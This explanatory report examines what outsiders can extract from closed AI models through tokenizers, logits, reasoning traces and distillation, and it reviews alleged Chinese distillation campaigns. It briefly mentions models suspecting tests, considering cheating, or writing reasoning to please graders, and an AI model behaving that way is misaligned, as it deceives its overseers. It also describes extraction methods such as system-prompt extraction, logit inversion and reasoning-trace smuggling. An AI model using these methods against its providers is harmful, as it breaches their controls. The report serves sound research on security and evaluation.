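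Hayase and colleagues applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that code made up 63% of the tokenizer's training data for GPT-3.5 and about 58% for the first two generations of Claude. They estimated the share of non-English text at 39% for GPT-4o, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5. A tokenizer's training data can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but Hayase and colleagues inferred 23% from the tokenizer. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer and the model on different mixtures.

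The method still works on any published tokenizer, but it reveals less about new models than it used to. Anthropic stopped publishing its tokenizers starting with Claude 3. OpenAI still publishes its tokenizers, but according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the one for its open-weight models is an extension of the one it used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. If a company reuses a tokenizer for years, the tokenizer can't show how the company's training data has changed since it was made.

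Newer work tests whether a tokenizer's training text included a particular dataset, an approach that *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) argue that rare strings are the best evidence. If a tokenizer has a token for an odd phrase that hardly appears outside a single web forum, its developer probably used that forum. A token for "the" doesn't help, because every tokenizer has one. Their test compares the real tokenizer with 8 to 20 that the analyst trains on similar text, while the best earlier method needed 96. At the vocabulary sizes companies use, the test still did better than chance against every defence they tried. It does less well in some settings where false alarms must be very rare, which would matter to anyone making a public accusation.

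Similar tests on the models themselves have a poor record, and Jain and colleagues cite a study in which many of them did little better than chance. Getting a model to recite its training text gives stronger evidence. Researchers first did this with GPT-2 and later with models trained to be well-behaved assistants. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, lists it among the known attacks on commercial services. It is harder to say how well it works on today's models, because researchers in the surveyed studies tested defences on real commercial services less than half as often as attacks. Recitation also yields only what a model has memorised, and an analyst who can't find the same passage elsewhere may not know whether it is genuine.

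### Telling one model from another

Each model's scores occupy their own region of the space of possible scores, so they can also identify the model. When Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The method could also distinguish the final version of one model from a copy saved slightly earlier in training. It needs only one full list of log-probabilities, while methods that identify a model from its text alone, for instance from patterns in its reasoning, need many outputs.

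In a 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues explain how to interpret a change in a model's scores. If the scores change but stay within the same region, the developer has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the network. If the region itself moves, the developer has retrained the model more thoroughly. A tester could use this to check whether the model on sale is the one it examined. That could have helped AISI with GPT-5.5, when it couldn't properly test the final configuration of the safeguards, though the method wouldn't detect a change to a separate safety filter. A rival could use the same method to track how often a developer retrains.

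### The document that Claude recited

The clearest recent leak of a training method came from an ordinary user. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to extract its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. The model's answers sometimes included a section called "soul_overview", which looked made up. But when Weiss regenerated the answer ten times, the text stayed the same apart from one dropped parenthesis, and he eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including through supervised learning (training on examples to imitate). She said most of the extracted versions were fairly faithful.

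Readers learned which values Anthropic wanted Claude to have, and that it teaches Claude these values partly by training it on a written description of its character. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, no other developer appeared to do this, so competitors may not have known about the method. Readers didn't learn how Anthropic turned the document into training examples, how many it used, or how much difference the training made.

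The leak also gave outsiders only a short head start. Anthropic had already planned to publish the document, and it released a version of more than 35,000 tokens on 21 January 2026, about seven weeks after Askell's confirmation (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). A tester with pre-release access could have found the text earlier, and a helpful-only version of the model might have recited it more readily. But without Askell's confirmation, a foreign government would have had only the consistency of the ten answers as evidence that the text was genuine.

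### What grey-box access would add

These teams recovered widths, the last layer of small models, rough data mixtures, memorised fragments and one internal document. None recovered a working copy of a model, its full training data or its training recipe (the sequence of training stages, the amount of data in each and the lessons from failed attempts). These results fit the RUSI taskforce's "low" rating for how much queries help with capability reconstruction. Finlayson and colleagues also doubt that knowing a model's width would help a competitor improve its own model. Distillation, which copies a model's behaviour without recovering its design, may be the greater danger to developers, though Carlini and colleagues leave that question open.

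Grey-box access would give a tester much of what providers took away from customers in 2024. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries because each one revealed only a few scores. If a tester received full lists of probabilities, covering every token in the vocabulary, it would need only slightly more lists than the model's width, or about 9,000 for a model as wide as LLaMA 65B. A model produces a new list for each token it writes, so a single long transcript could be enough. The developer would see nothing unusual, because the tester could do the calculation afterwards on data from a normal safety test.

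Token probabilities can also reveal information about text that the tester isn't supposed to see. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to reconstruct a hidden prompt from them. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), the top 20 scores predicted details of the input unrelated to the question better than chance. A tester who already has the system prompt would gain little from this, unless the developer had inserted other, secret instructions. Probabilities would also show where a closed tokenizer splits words, which is much of what an analyst needs to test for particular datasets.

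Carlini and colleagues suggest that an outsider with permission to fine-tune a model could infer how the provider's fine-tuning service works by comparing the model's last layer before and after. Access to activations would probably reveal more than any of these methods, because activations expose the layers that Khilar couldn't determine from outputs. Hurel and colleagues count limited access to activations as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues reserve it for their highest level, so "grey-box" is as ambiguous as "white-box".

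A developer could give a tester token probabilities and still keep the model's width secret by limiting how many it releases. To estimate how often a model would give a particular dangerous answer, a tester needs the probabilities of the tokens in that answer and hardly any others. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many scores a user can collect for each prompt, but noted that an attacker could spread queries over many accounts, and that a provider would have to monitor all its users to stop this. With a single named tester on a dedicated account, the developer would only have to track the scores that account collects.

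## Experiments on training a rival model from reasoning traces

Outsiders have recovered only fragments of any closed model's design, but a rival may not need the design. It can use distillation, training its own model (the student) to imitate what a better model (the teacher) writes. A foreign tester's main advantage in distillation is access to raw reasoning traces, and several teams have measured how much those traces help a student.

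### How distillation works

A developer first collects questions, usually ones with checkable answers, such as maths or programming problems. It gives them to the teacher model and stores the responses, including the reasoning traces if it can get them. It then checks the responses, for example by comparing the answers with known solutions or by running the code, and discards the bad ones. Finally, it trains the student model to predict the text of the remaining responses, one token at a time.

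*HEAL* (2026), a paper on distilling reasoning, writes the last step as a penalty that training tries to reduce. Measured in bits, the penalty for one question is

L = −Σ log₂ P(trace token | question, earlier trace tokens) − Σ log₂ P(answer token | question, trace, earlier answer tokens)

where P is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. A token that the student expected with 50% probability adds 1 bit, and one it expected with 99% probability adds almost nothing. If the developer has no traces, the first sum disappears and the student can learn only from the answer.

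Suppose pens cost £2 for three and a model is asked the price of 12. The right method gives £8, but so does subtracting four from the number of pens. A student model that sees only answers needs more examples to tell the two methods apart, while a trace that goes from 12 pens to four packs to £8 shows the method directly. Traces also contain far more text than answers. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights, averaged about 6,100 tokens. The main alternative to training on traces is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In its usual form, the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded.

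*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out that reasoning traces often include self-talk that contains little reasoning and is hard for student models trained on the traces to predict.

### Two results from early 2025

DeepSeek showed how well distillation could work when it released R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six smaller open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these distilled models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

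The smallest student came much closer to R1 on some tests than on others. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 81.4% to R1's 91.6% on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. But it scored only 32.6% to R1's 87.1% on JEEBench, which has harder problems in physics, chemistry and maths, and 27.6% to R1's 74.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. From MATH500 alone, the student would seem to have nearly caught up with R1. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns against this inference, because matching the teacher on one measure doesn't show that the student kept the teacher's other abilities.

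*s1* (2025) used far less data. It narrowed 59,000 questions down to 1,000 and paired them with traces from a Google reasoning model. Fine-tuning on these produced a model that reasoned well and scored higher when allowed to think for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that models could show the same rise without any distillation, mostly because forcing them to stop early lowered their scores at the shortest thinking times. So s1 is evidence that 1,000 well-chosen traces can improve a model, but not that they teach it a new way to use thinking time. The model also probably knew most of the mathematics before fine-tuning, since 1,000 examples can't cover much of it.

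### Traces, summaries and answers compared

*s1* and *DeepSeek-R1* do not establish how much of the benefit came from the traces rather than the answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared traces with answers on three small student models, using GSM8K (school maths word problems) and the harder MATH benchmark.

| Student | GSM8K, trained on traces | GSM8K, trained on answers only | MATH, trained on traces | MATH, trained on answers only |
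|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

These gaps probably overstate how much the students learned from the traces. A student trained to give only the answer may stop writing out its working, and so do worse than it could have before training. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing the students before any training. They trained two students, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 questions, with R1 as the teacher.

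| Training material | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% | 28.9% | 13.1% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% | 25.6% | 11.7% |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% | 33.2% | 9.8% |

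Training on answers alone did little for Llama outside programming and made Qwen worse on every test. Adding summaries helped slightly. Training on ten thousand full traces from mixed questions clearly worked best for maths and science, but it left both models far behind their teacher, R1. Qwen closed about a quarter of the gap with R1 on JEEBench and about a tenth on LiveCodeBench, while Llama got worse at programming.

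### Why developers hide traces and testers want them

Developers hide traces because of results like these. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, calls reasoning traces a prime target for anyone who wants to copy a model without permission. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that its hidden traces, which it calls "protected reasoning", can contain information withheld from the final answer. That information can include system prompts, safety policies or a user's private details, so a developer would have some reason to hide traces even if no one could train on them.

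Anthropic has summarised Claude's thinking by default since Claude Opus 4. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also began shortening many of the remarks that the model writes between tool calls with the release of Claude Fable 5.

Testers want the raw reasoning text because a final answer may not show whether the model suspected a test or considered cheating. Apollo couldn't compare Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it didn't have Sol's reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning are a poor substitute. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that they can add claims that weren't in the original and obscure key steps, so a tester could easily miss a crucial sentence.

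Raw traces aren't a perfect record of what a model is doing either. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic discovered it had accidentally let a model's reasoning influence its training rewards, in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Training of this kind can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. But testers and rivals still learn more from an imperfect trace than from a summary of it. The developer can't give a tester the evidence it needs for this work while withholding the best material for distillation, because they are the same text.

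### How much hiding protects

Hiding traces would achieve little if a rival could reconstruct good enough versions from what the developer still shows, and Zhang and colleagues found that this is partly possible. They produced artificial traces that resembled R1's real ones in length and vocabulary, and student models learned much more from these than from answers or summaries. In a few tests the students did better than with the real traces, perhaps because the artificial ones left out the dead ends.

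The gains are smaller when measured against a student that has had no extra training. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, with help from a much weaker open model, the students improved by zero to six percentage points in maths and science and got worse at programming. The maths and science scores were mostly higher when they used R1 instead of the weaker model. But R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and anyone can collect its traces. Students trained directly on those traces did roughly as well, so there is little point in copying the closed model when R1 is available.

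*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most such comparisons stop too early, because a serious rival would distil first and then continue with reinforcement learning. In the experiments, students trained on approximate traces initially did worse than students trained on full ones, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. This also happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose real traces the team had obtained through a weakness that they reported to the companies. However, the students had at most 3 billion parameters, and the team tested only maths.

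OpenAI has reported a result that seems to conflict with Javaheri and colleagues' finding. *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those given exact traces did better than those given summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and O'Shei gives no scores. The two findings are still compatible, because OpenAI's students trained on the summaries themselves, while Javaheri and colleagues first turned the summaries into something closer to full traces. The tasks also differed, and a long hacking exercise may involve many decisions that a summary leaves out.

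Anthropic's measurements suggest that the effect of its summaries depends on the subject. When the company trained models on transcripts from its own service, the summaries clearly reduced the benefit of this training for coding and hacking tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Companies are also getting better at stopping customers from extracting the real traces. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of one type of extraction attack fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The harder it is for even determined customers to extract traces, the greater the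 advantage of a tester who has official access to them.

### Defences that spoil the text

A developer could also show traces but make them bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani, Trockman and colleagues, proposed a way to do this as the model writes. At each step, the model usually has several plausible next tokens, and the method shifts its choice towards those that would harm a student model's training. It estimates which tokens those are using a small stand-in student. For the same teacher accuracy, students learned much less from the altered traces than from ordinary ones.

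This protection can give honest users less readable text, more wrong answers and slower responses. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and loops, while text from a rival method, DOGe, changes subject abruptly or repeats itself. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases in which the final answer was still right but the reasoning had become incoherent or had drifted between languages. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which stronger protection tends to produce less natural text and more wrong answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), the best existing defence took 2.9 times as long as normal generation on GSM8K, and a faster alternative took 1.6 times as long.

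Newer methods try to reduce these drawbacks by changing a trace after the model has written it. In the trace-rewriting study, this cut the GSM8K score of a Llama-3.2-3B student from 57.7% to 8.6%, almost as low as when it was trained on answers alone. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) disrupted the style of traces and found that students still did badly after a standard paraphrasing program rewrote the text.

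These numbers mostly apply to a rival who trains on whatever it receives. In *The Distillation Game*, students that adapted to the defence scored roughly 50% higher than students that didn't. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested only attackers who didn't adapt, and treats its results as an upper limit on the protection. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with a student trained on clean traces. Only the strongest setting, which also severely degraded the teacher, did lasting damage. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product, so antidistillation sampling doesn't look like a practical defence against a rival who has the resources for further training.

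Blocking suspicious requests burdens most users less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers, although a customer whose legitimate request is blocked may still have to pay for it.

Altered outputs are a bigger problem for a tester than blocked ones, because a tester who unknowingly measured a weakened model would underestimate what it could do. Fable 5 launched with invisible safeguards that made it less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would make the safeguards visible (WinBuzzer, 2026). A host that wants credible results has to turn such safeguards off for the tester, which gives the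 tester cleaner training material than any customer receives.

### Whether traces reveal how the teacher was trained

So far the experiments show that student models can copy a skill. A rival would gain more from learning how the developer produced that skill, because it could then apply the method to a larger model or a different subject.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) argues that in distillation, a student model copies the relationship between the teacher's inputs and outputs, and only for the kinds of input in the training set. The teacher's ability also limits the student's. Distillation alone doesn't require the student to arrive at this behaviour in the same way as the teacher.

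However, the student may copy more than either model's developer intended. *Imprinting* (2026) made cautious and less cautious versions of the same teachers and used them to teach ordinary tasks. Students picked up some of their teacher's attitude to harm along with the skill. This happened consistently for one family of teachers and less consistently for another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* expects illicit copies to lose the original's safeguards. That is surely true of separate filters, but *Imprinting* suggests that some of the teacher's caution could survive. By the same logic, traces from a helpful-only model could make a student more willing to do harm. The effect also appeared when students learned only from the teacher's scores for the students' own text, so withholding the teacher's writing wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

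Traces can reveal something about what the teacher's training rewarded. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi and Astorga (2025) inferred a reward function from a teacher's traces, meaning a rule that scores each step of reasoning. Training with this rule beat plain imitation in most of their settings. Using it to choose among a model's candidate answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and the rule located faulty steps with up to 86.1% accuracy. *rePIRL* (2026), which has a similar aim, explains that a rival could combine such a rule with its own rewards, for example to shorten the reasoning.

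But a rule that works needn't be the one the developer used, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable outcomes, and the model began to verify its work and reconsider its approach. Someone who read its traces might conclude that DeepSeek had rewarded checking, but the model could have learned to check because it helped get the answers right. The Frontier Model Forum accurately describes some uses of traces as "reverse-engineering" a model's approach to problems, but that is different from working out how the model was trained.

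The training recipe is even harder to recover. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was less readable than that of R1, which went through extra stages of training on examples. An expert might guess from a messy trace that a developer had skipped those stages, but couldn't tell from this how much data the developer used, where the data came from or which experiments failed. None of these studies recovered such details from traces, so the RUSI taskforce's "low" rating for capability reconstruction from queries seems to hold for raw traces too.

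A rival can, however, keep improving a student without the teacher or its recipe. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation widened the range of problems that a student could solve at least occasionally, and that reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

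1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem, 16 attempts include a success only 28% of the time, so reinforcement learning often has nothing to strengthen. If training on traces raises the success rate to 20%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises to 97%. Even mediocre traces can therefore be a good start, and the teacher model's ability no longer limits the student once the student learns from its own successes.

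It is less clear how much a rival needs to start from another model's traces. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, the opposite of what DeepSeek reported for small models. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was far stronger than the 14-billion-parameter model Javaheri's team used, which may explain the difference. A student model can also learn from its own work. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), four student models learned more from refined versions of their own attempts than from answers alone.

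### What several thousand raw traces would be worth

AISI's test of whether Astra would attack outsiders included 999 runs under two sets of instructions, so a tester that ran a handful of such tests could have several thousand traces, more than s1 used. Anthropic's risk report counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology.

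A tester's traces would cover far fewer kinds of task than their number suggests. The s1 dataset contains 1,000 varied questions chosen from 59,000, while a tester may run one scenario hundreds of times to see how often something happens. A student model trained on those runs would learn little beyond that scenario. No tester could use them to make a general copy of the teacher, and they wouldn't reveal its weights, training data or training method.

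The same traces could be unusually good material for teaching the skills under test. They would show a frontier model working through difficult hacking problems, possibly without refusals, and the tester's scores would separate the successes from the failures. A rival could use the successful runs to prepare its own model for reinforcement learning on similar tasks, or derive a rough rule for grading that model's reasoning. Its specialists could also read the traces to learn the tactics. Nobody has published an experiment with a frontier teacher and a few thousand traces from dangerous-capability tests, so the size of the gain is unknown. The closest evidence is OpenAI's result for security tasks, which suggests that exact traces are more useful than summaries for such tasks.

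The gain would also depend on the rival's own models. A state whose best model matched the teacher would learn little, because its own traces would be just as good. A state without the computing power for reinforcement learning would get a somewhat better small model and then be unable to improve it further. The traces would probably help most if the rival was a few months behind and had plenty of computing power, which roughly describes China if AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in hacking ability is right.

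## Recorded campaigns to extract capabilities through public access

Once a model is on sale, a rival that can get an account can query it and collect its outputs without an evaluation agreement. American developers say that Chinese companies have done this millions of times. These campaigns are the best available guide to what a rival can get without a test, which is the baseline for judging how much a test adds. Nearly all the public information about them comes from the American companies that complained or from the US government, and China disputes it.

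### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell access.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and politically safe answers | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
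| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, and later Claude's reasoning traces | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata and infrastructure pointed to MiniMax, and the timing fitted its public product roadmap |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. If a rival can react that fast, a foreign tester loses its head start on anything customers will also see about a day after release.

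Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It published descriptions of its evidence and one approximate example of a prompt, but not the logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The counts are probably less certain than the attributions, because Anthropic had to judge which requests belonged to which campaign. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

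Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American export controls on advanced chips. In the same post, it argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on extraction from American models, and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. These interests give Anthropic a reason to emphasise the scale of the campaigns, though not an obvious reason to invent them.

Other American reports are broadly similar. Google reported a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House alleged that campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy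 accounts". These reports may not be independent, because Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other developers and the authorities.

### The US government's accusations

In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The accusation followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

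Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published a warning about distillation from American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic had identified. According to the agencies, the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the Chinese government probably knew about this, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

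For each company, the agencies list the American models it used and often the skills it wanted. They say, for instance, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and K3 on data from Fable 5. They don't present the logs or documents behind these statements. An agency that intercepts foreign communications may have good evidence that it can't publish, but some of the details it did publish are hard to accept as written.

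The advisory claims that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and those three American models came out in August and September of that year, after the period the advisory gives. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but that wouldn't explain the dates. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so learning from it hardly counts as extracting secret capabilities. These problems make the advisory a poor source for which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

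The agencies have a clear interest here, because they present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership and the US government was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies. They infer that distillation is central partly from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped them.

### Campaigns for hidden reasoning

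Most of the exchanges Anthropic counted seem to have produced ordinary answers. Two later cases involve the raw reasoning that developers hide from customers. This reasoning is also one of the main things a formal tester may receive.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported a coordinated campaign to extract this protected reasoning from its models. The operators got models to reproduce hidden reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking its encryption or getting into stored user conversations. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

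These figures count prompts and users, not the traces the operators obtained. But 16,000 prompts in two days is more than the roughly 10,000 transcripts Anthropic uses as its threshold for a successful distillation attack. If most of the prompts yielded traces, the operators could have collected a useful training set in that time.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected. As Johnson points out, OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company declined to share more "for security reasons". Based on what is public, the attribution is weaker than Anthropic's, which describes the kind of evidence used. OpenAI also has a policy interest. It has called on Congress to legislate and strengthen export controls, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026),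 an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article also reports that OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

In the second case, the people responsible are known because they described the extraction themselves. In August 2026, researchers at Xint, a security software company, found a flaw that let them obtain raw reasoning traces from OpenAI's frontier models. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) includes part of a trace from GPT-5.6 Sol working on a small programming puzzle. The method worked at every level of reasoning effort the team tried. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000.

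Xint gains publicity from a dramatic finding, and it claims in its article that the flaw allowed large-scale distillation. Its example is a trace of about 400 tokens, far shorter than the R1 traces Zhang and colleagues used. Still, OpenAI's confirmation makes this the best-documented of these cases. The case shows that customers could get real traces, but the researchers' discovery isn't evidence that any rival used the flaw.

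For at least two months, then, a sufficiently skilled customer could also get the GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning that a foreign tester would have had through official access. The tester's access became more exclusive again once OpenAI fixed the flaw. How much raw traces add to what a government could learn through public access therefore depends on how well the developer is protecting them at the time.

### Replies from China

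Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded to Anthropic's February accusations when iTiger reported on them in *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded sarcastically to the claims about Kimi K3. Shen (2026) quotes him in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* as saying that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

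This reply is less decisive than it sounds. Anthropic was already changing Fable's safeguards in June, after complaints from researchers, so some people had access before 1 July. Developers also add most distilled data late in training, so Moonshot could have spent months training K3 on other material and added some of Fable's outputs near the end. A few weeks would have left little time for this, though, and the US government has published no evidence that it happened.

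The Chinese government first responded in a Ministry of Commerce statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The Georgetown University centre that translated the statement notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. On 9 September, the ministry called a further round of American accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson accused the United States of double standards, since some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

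At least one good example supports the ministry's view that distillation is normal in the industry. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia Capital also notes that this was legal because Moonshot publishes Kimi as an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their outputs. The example doesn't rebut the claim that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation.

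Some of the outside experts Shen quotes made a different objection. They argued that a model's output isn't under copyright, so using it can't be intellectual property theft. This legal argument has no bearing on how much a rival gained.

### How much distillation explains

Several researchers accept that the campaigns happened but doubt that they explain much of China's progress. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, makes the most detailed case in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects in response to Anthropic's February post.

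Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. Moonshot and MiniMax ran much larger campaigns. If each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies together collected 150 to 400 billion. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 held about 20 billion, and Lambert considers it reasonable to make such a dataset ten times larger. He concludes that the data could have meaningfully improved Moonshot's and MiniMax's models but wasn't "a crucial factor" in what the companies can do.

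One reason is that quantity is a crude measure. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's outputs makes the student model worse, so using Claude's answers to build a better model takes research. Lambert adds in a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams building open reasoning models have had trouble replacing smaller teachers with more powerful ones. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3.

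The other main reason is reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to. In this stage a model learns from its own attempts, so another company's outputs are of little use as training text. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes this argument. Its author works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models and so has some interest in defending the practice. According to the essay, the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied tasks and grading attempts reliably, which each company has to work out for itself. The essay also argues that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write out their reasoning, as American ones do, and that they distil mainly because it is cheaper.

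Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that ending distillation would be a "temporary setback for some labs" and would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups that have plenty of their own data.

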